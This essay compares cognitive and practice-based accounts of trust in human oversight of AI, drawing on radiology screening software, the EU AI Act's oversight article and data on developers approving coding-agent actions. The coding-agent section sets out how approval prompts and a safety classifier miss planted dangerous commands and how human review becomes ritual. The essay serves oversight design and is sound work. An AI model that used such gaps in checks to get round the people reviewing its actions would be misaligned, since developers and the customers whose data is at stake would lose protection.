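Suppose a radiologist sees that the software has marked a faint patch in dense tissue. She searches the record and finds 200 similar marks from the past four years, eight of them on cancers. Her colleagues recalled 50 of the 200 women, including six of the eight with cancer. She now knows that about 4 per cent of such marks are on cancers, and she can cite these cases if colleagues ask why she recalled this woman. If she finds no similar cases, the image may be unlike any the software has handled, which is a reason to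 rely less on its mark.

Such a record could also mislead her. The clinic learns within weeks whether a recalled woman has cancer, but it may not learn for years about a cancer in a woman it returned to routine screening. Recent entries would therefore make ignoring a mark look safer than it is. A software update could make older entries a poor guide. The record would need to show which version produced each mark and which outcomes are still unknown.

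Different people need different accounts from the same record. An auditor might want each version's accuracy over time, while a radiologist wants it for one type of feature in one region of the breast. At a treatment meeting, a surgeon may need two or three comparable cases and a sentence about each. Procter and colleagues want users to be able to choose among several kinds of explanation, such as a map of the areas that most affected a score or the smallest change to the image that would have altered it. They leave open whether the system or the clinician presenting the case should adapt the account for the surgeon.

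They call this combination of explanations, records, audits and staff procedures a "trust architecture". The architecture is still a proposal, and they acknowledge that validating and auditing a system may offset some of the savings it promised. A designer who holds the cognitive account could still adopt the searchable record, because it would give each reader better information. She would test whether readers' estimates of the software's accuracy improved. A designer who sees trust as a practice would also check whether staff used the record to question one another's decisions and the software's settings.

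### Before the purchase and after the update

In *Trust in Clinical AI*, Browne, Bakker and colleagues widen the period that designers should consider by listing points at which clinicians' trust can change, from before a system is developed, through its training and testing, to its use and later monitoring. Pathologists in one study wanted to know whose judgements had trained the AI, much as they would ask where a colleague had trained. Clinicians in another study did not expect to decide whether to trust a tool each time it made a recommendation, and looked to clinical trials instead. If so, a display that appears with each recommendation comes rather late to shape their trust.

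Browne and colleagues report a survey of radiologists who use BoneXpert, which estimates a child's bone age from an X-ray. Performance data and peer-reviewed publications were the most important sources of trust for 71 per cent of them. Yet 82 per cent still assessed the X-rays themselves to some degree, so trust based on published evidence did not stop radiologists from checking.

Browne and colleagues keep Lee and See's definition of trust as an attitude, so their paper shows that someone can study the whole life of a system without accepting the practice-based account. The paper lists things that may affect trust but gives little indication of how much each one matters, and they say that researchers still need to study this in actual clinics. For a designer, the list is most useful as a reminder to give someone a continuing job after launch. At Duke, for example, a committee changed the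 workflow after a month of feedback on Sepsis Watch.

### The power to object

A decision is contestable if someone can challenge it, get an answer and have it changed. *Rethinking the Role of AI with Physicians in Oncology* (Verma, Mlynar and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with seven medical-imaging experts, which suggested that physicians' trust in AI depended more on their experiences of contesting it than on whether they accepted AI in general. The physicians wanted to supervise both the AI's results and the process that produced them.

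Seven interviews are too few to show how common this is, and both accounts of trust can explain it. If trust is a state of mind, a physician who challenges an AI learns where it fails, which improves her attitude toward it or at least makes that attitude more accurate. Challenging the AI and dealing with its answer may also be what trusting it means in her department, which fits the view of trust as a practice.

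An override button gives her only part of this power. She can reject one score, but if the software keeps making the same mistake, she must reject it again for every patient. To contest the practice, she needs a way to reach whoever can change the threshold, retrain the software or stop using it. The patient needs a separate route, because she cannot press the button and may not know that software was involved in reading her mammogram.

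Objections can also introduce errors, since people working with AI often replace its right answers with wrong ones. A clinic could record how often a second reader agrees with the objections. If the second reader agrees with 30 of 40 objections to low scores, the manager should reconsider the threshold. If the second reader agrees with only two, the radiologists may need to see more of the cases in which the software was right.

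### Organised distrust

People who oversee an AI can be careless, badly trained or under pressure to agree with it. To address this problem, the legal scholar Johann Laux draws on democratic theory in "Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence" (2023). He borrows the idea that citizens can trust a government partly because elections, courts and limited terms of office are designed on the assumption that officials may abuse their power. Laux proposes six principles for applying this idea to human oversight of AI: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited competence of institutions, justiciability and accountability, and transparency.

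The rules of a screening clinic could require overseers to give reasons, serve for limited periods and decide difficult cases together. The people who bought the software would not also audit it. A woman screened there could take a complaint to an outside body, and the clinic would publish its results. Nobody would need to suspect a colleague to check her work, because the rules would require checks on everyone.

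On the cognitive account, such rules have a drawback because, as Mayer and colleagues warned, strong controls can inhibit trust. A reader whose every decision goes to a panel may never find out whether her colleagues think she is competent. Laux would presumably reply that patients need trustworthy oversight more than staff need to feel trusted. That seems right for cancer screening, but it is less obvious for a small team whose mistakes do little harm.

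### Blame without control

An arrangement that makes people answer for decisions can also make them answer for things they could not have prevented. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human in an automated system may absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the crew lost control. Much of the blame fell on the crew, although automation had left pilots with little practice for such a situation.

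The radiologist could be in the same position. Her name is on the form for every image the software assigned to her alone, although she did not choose the threshold, has a minute for each image and cannot ask for help. A designer can look for this problem by asking, for each thing a person must answer for, whether she has the information, time and authority to change it. If she lacks any of these, the clinic should provide it or make someone else answerable.

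In "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022), Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues that people generally cannot perform the oversight expected of them. The policies then do harm by making faulty algorithms seem acceptable, since an agency can point to the human in the loop. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would review this case before the agency could use the algorithm.

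This criticism applies to practice-based design as much as to training and displays. Second readers, auditors and committee members are also people, so a clinic that adds them without testing them has only added more humans to the loop. Green's proposal does allow for not using the system, an option the other proposals tend to overlook.

Checks can also turn into ritual. In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that audits can reassure people without revealing much about the work. A radiologist can write "benign appearance" each time she ignores a mark, and a second reader can copy what she wrote. Both have filled in the form correctly, but it doesn't show whether either of them looked at the images properly. Clinics can test the second check by planting images with known cancers and seeing whether it finds them, whereas counting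 forms measures only compliance.

### One article of law, two accounts

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight of high-risk AI systems, draws on both ideas of design. It requires providers to supply these systems in a way that enables overseers to understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of a possible tendency to rely too much on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. A radiologist who has this awareness, which the Act treats as a protection, may still not know which of the day's scores is wrong.

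The article's last paragraph takes the other approach. When a remote biometric identification system matches someone's face to a list, for example, nobody may act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Article 12 requires the system's logs to identify these people, so there is a record of who must answer for the check. Both requirements apply whatever the two people think of the software. However, EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

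Separate checks may still not be independent, because if both people see the same confident match before they look at the faces, they may make the same mistake. Laux finds that the Act addresses overseers' competence but gives little guidance on how to make oversight effective. The EU has postponed the rules, so there is time to work this out. According to The National Law Review in July 2026, the rules for high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover.

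### A developer approves a command

Coding agents pose a similar design problem, with much more data. These AI programs write software and take actions along the way, such as running commands, reading files or installing other programs. An agent may stop and ask the developer to approve an action. Later, a colleague may review the finished code as a pull request, a package of proposed changes to the shared code. These are separate checks, because a command can delete a database without leaving any trace in the code.

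In February 2026, Anthropic published figures on how people's use of its agent, Claude Code, changes with experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of work steps compared with 5 per cent for new users.

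Anthropic said the shift suggested "a steady accumulation of trust". *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), The Greek Courier's repost of the study, includes Anthropic's caveat that Claude Code asked about every action by default at the time, so some users may have changed the setting to suit themselves. People who disliked the agent are also unlikely to have reached 750 sessions.

The rise in interruptions doesn't show that experienced users had become more watchful. Someone who approves each action has little need to interrupt. Suppose all users interrupt 1 per cent of steps when they approve actions one by one and 21 per cent when they let the agent run, and that sessions have equal numbers of steps. With 20 per cent of sessions running freely, the overall rate is

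0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 21 = 5 per cent.

With 40 per cent it is

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 21 = 9 per cent.

These invented rates reproduce both of Anthropic's figures although nobody becomes more or less careful within either way of working.

### What approval catches

By August, Anthropic had decided that asking users to approve every action was a poor safeguard. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of permission requests. That rate alone does not prove they were careless. If 3 requests in 100 deserve refusal, a developer who refuses exactly those three and one who refuses three at random both approve 97 per cent. The same users rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans, which suggests that they scrutinised plans more closely or that plans were more often wrong.

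A controlled test gives better evidence. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent, and in each session it replaced the text of one request with a plainly dangerous command. Testers refused the command 13.6 per cent of the time, and the rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's "auto mode", in which a second program called a classifier judges each action, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Readers can calculate how far the two checks overlapped from the company's published totals.

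| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

Adding the testers' refusals to auto mode would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943, or from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. The testers caught 15 per cent of the commands that auto mode caught, but only 5 per cent of those it missed. Six cases are few, but they suggest that adding a second reviewer may help least with the commands that the first one misses.

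The testers were not working on their own projects, so developers may do better when a command threatens their own work. Anthropic was also justifying a change to its own product. It gives no figure for how many safe commands auto mode blocked in this test, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have caught every dangerous command.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the others it was 67 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who had heard of security incidents or worrying practices were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who hadn't (70 per cent against 43). Awareness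 of risk did not make them more careful, which is a problem for designers who rely on that awareness. The sample was not representative, and the developers reported their own habits.

The survey also found that the independence developers gave their agents varied far more between developers (27.6 per cent of the variance) than between activities such as testing and planning (2.1 per cent). A defender of the cognitive account would expect this if attitudes decide how people use agents. But the developers worked in different organisations, so some of the variation may come from their employers' rules.

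### Twice the code, and not twice the reviewers

A single developer's approvals are only part of the loop. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a target of doubling output with AI. Among the 564 who were active for at least three months, average monthly pull requests per active developer rose 2.09 times, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent, a change that He and colleagues call essentially flat. The share that undid earlier changes did not rise.

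Meanwhile, the company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while its pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share with automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were now 310, of which about 65 had a written human comment, compared with 39 before. People were therefore doing more substantive review in total, but about 99 pull requests had no human review, compared with 11 before.

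A shortage of reviewers, together with a decision to let software do more of the checking, explains the figures better than reviewers' trust in AI-written code does. He and colleagues did not ask reviewers about trust, but one of their comparisons counts against it as an explanation. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, those with an AI label were about as likely as the others to get a human review, but they attracted more comments and took about 20 per cent longer to get from first review to merging. Reviewers may still have come to trust the automated reviewer, but that trust would have affected all code alike.

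The share of pull requests that people approved without comment stayed near 50 per cent, but the number of such approvals given by a typical reviewer roughly doubled. Some were surely sound judgements on simple changes. Others may have been the kind of ritual Power describes, and the company could not tell the two apart with its measures. Stable figures for reverted changes are evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but He and colleagues warn that these figures miss many defects and maintenance problems.

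The burden on reviewers has led to new rules. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) describes open-source projects that generally allow AI assistance but require contributors to disclose it and a human to remain accountable. Making a human accountable does little if that person hasn't read the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites evidence that many AI-generated pull requests get no review at all, and that people who do get involved often steer the agent instead of inspecting its code independently.

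### Two designs for the same agent

Suppose a company asks two designers to decide how its developers should approve a coding agent's actions. One holds the cognitive account of trust, and the other holds the practice-based account.

| | Cognitive account | Practice-based account |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | The developer's trust in each kind of action matches the agent's reliability | The team can prevent, notice and undo harmful actions, and someone with the power to act answers for each |
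| At a request | Show what the command will do, how risky it is and how often similar ones went wrong | Decide who handles it: the classifier, the developer or a second developer |
| Record | The developer's decisions and their results, as feedback for her | Actions, approvals and reasons, in a form the whole team can search |
| After a harmful action | Find out what she believed and correct it | Find out who could have stopped it and change the rule |
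| Measures | Accuracy of her expectations; dangerous commands refused and safe ones allowed | Share of risky actions with an independent check; time taken to notice and undo harm; whether objections change the rules |

The designers would agree on much. Both would ask for approval less often and at better moments, since people read requests less carefully when there are many of them. Both would plant dangerous commands to test whether the checks work. They would also limit what the agent can reach and make its actions easy to undo, so that a mistaken approval does less harm. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more independence, in more than half of the answers they asked for agents whose actions are bounded, observable or reversible.

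They would first disagree about records. Only 20 per cent of the developers surveyed logged or audited agents' actions. The cognitive designer might accept this if a log would not change what the developer believes when she decides. The designer's colleague would want the log for other people, such as an engineer who has to find out why a database is empty.

The cognitive designer and the practice-minded designer would also judge a quick approval differently. If a developer knows from long experience that a command is safe and approves it in a second, the cognitive designer sees well-calibrated trust. The practice-minded designer asks whether anyone could later explain why she approved it. The practice-minded designer has the better case when the command changes a live payment system. For routine commands the cognitive designer does, because developers who had to give a reason for every one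 would write the same empty phrase hundreds of times a day.

The two designers disagree most about what it means when developers approve fewer actions themselves. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans. A developer who had never chosen a setting would then see far fewer approval requests, although her opinion of the agent might not have changed. A fall in requests therefore cannot by itself show that trust has grown. The practice-minded designer would call it a new division of work, and could reasonably call it a better one if the classifier catches more than tired developers do. The cognitive designer would want to know whether the developer understands what the classifier lets through or may now assume that anything it allows is safe.

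The new division of work also does not settle who is responsible for the commands that the classifier misses. Anthropic says auto mode does not eliminate risk and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Developers are therefore left with the most dangerous decisions, which they may by then have had little practice in making. If a developer approves a command that wipes out customers' data, she could be in Elish's moral crumple zone. The cognitive designer would prepare her by saving her attention for such requests and giving her practice on planted ones. The practice-minded designer would have a second developer review the request without seeing the first one's decision, and would also hold whoever chose the default settings accountable for them.
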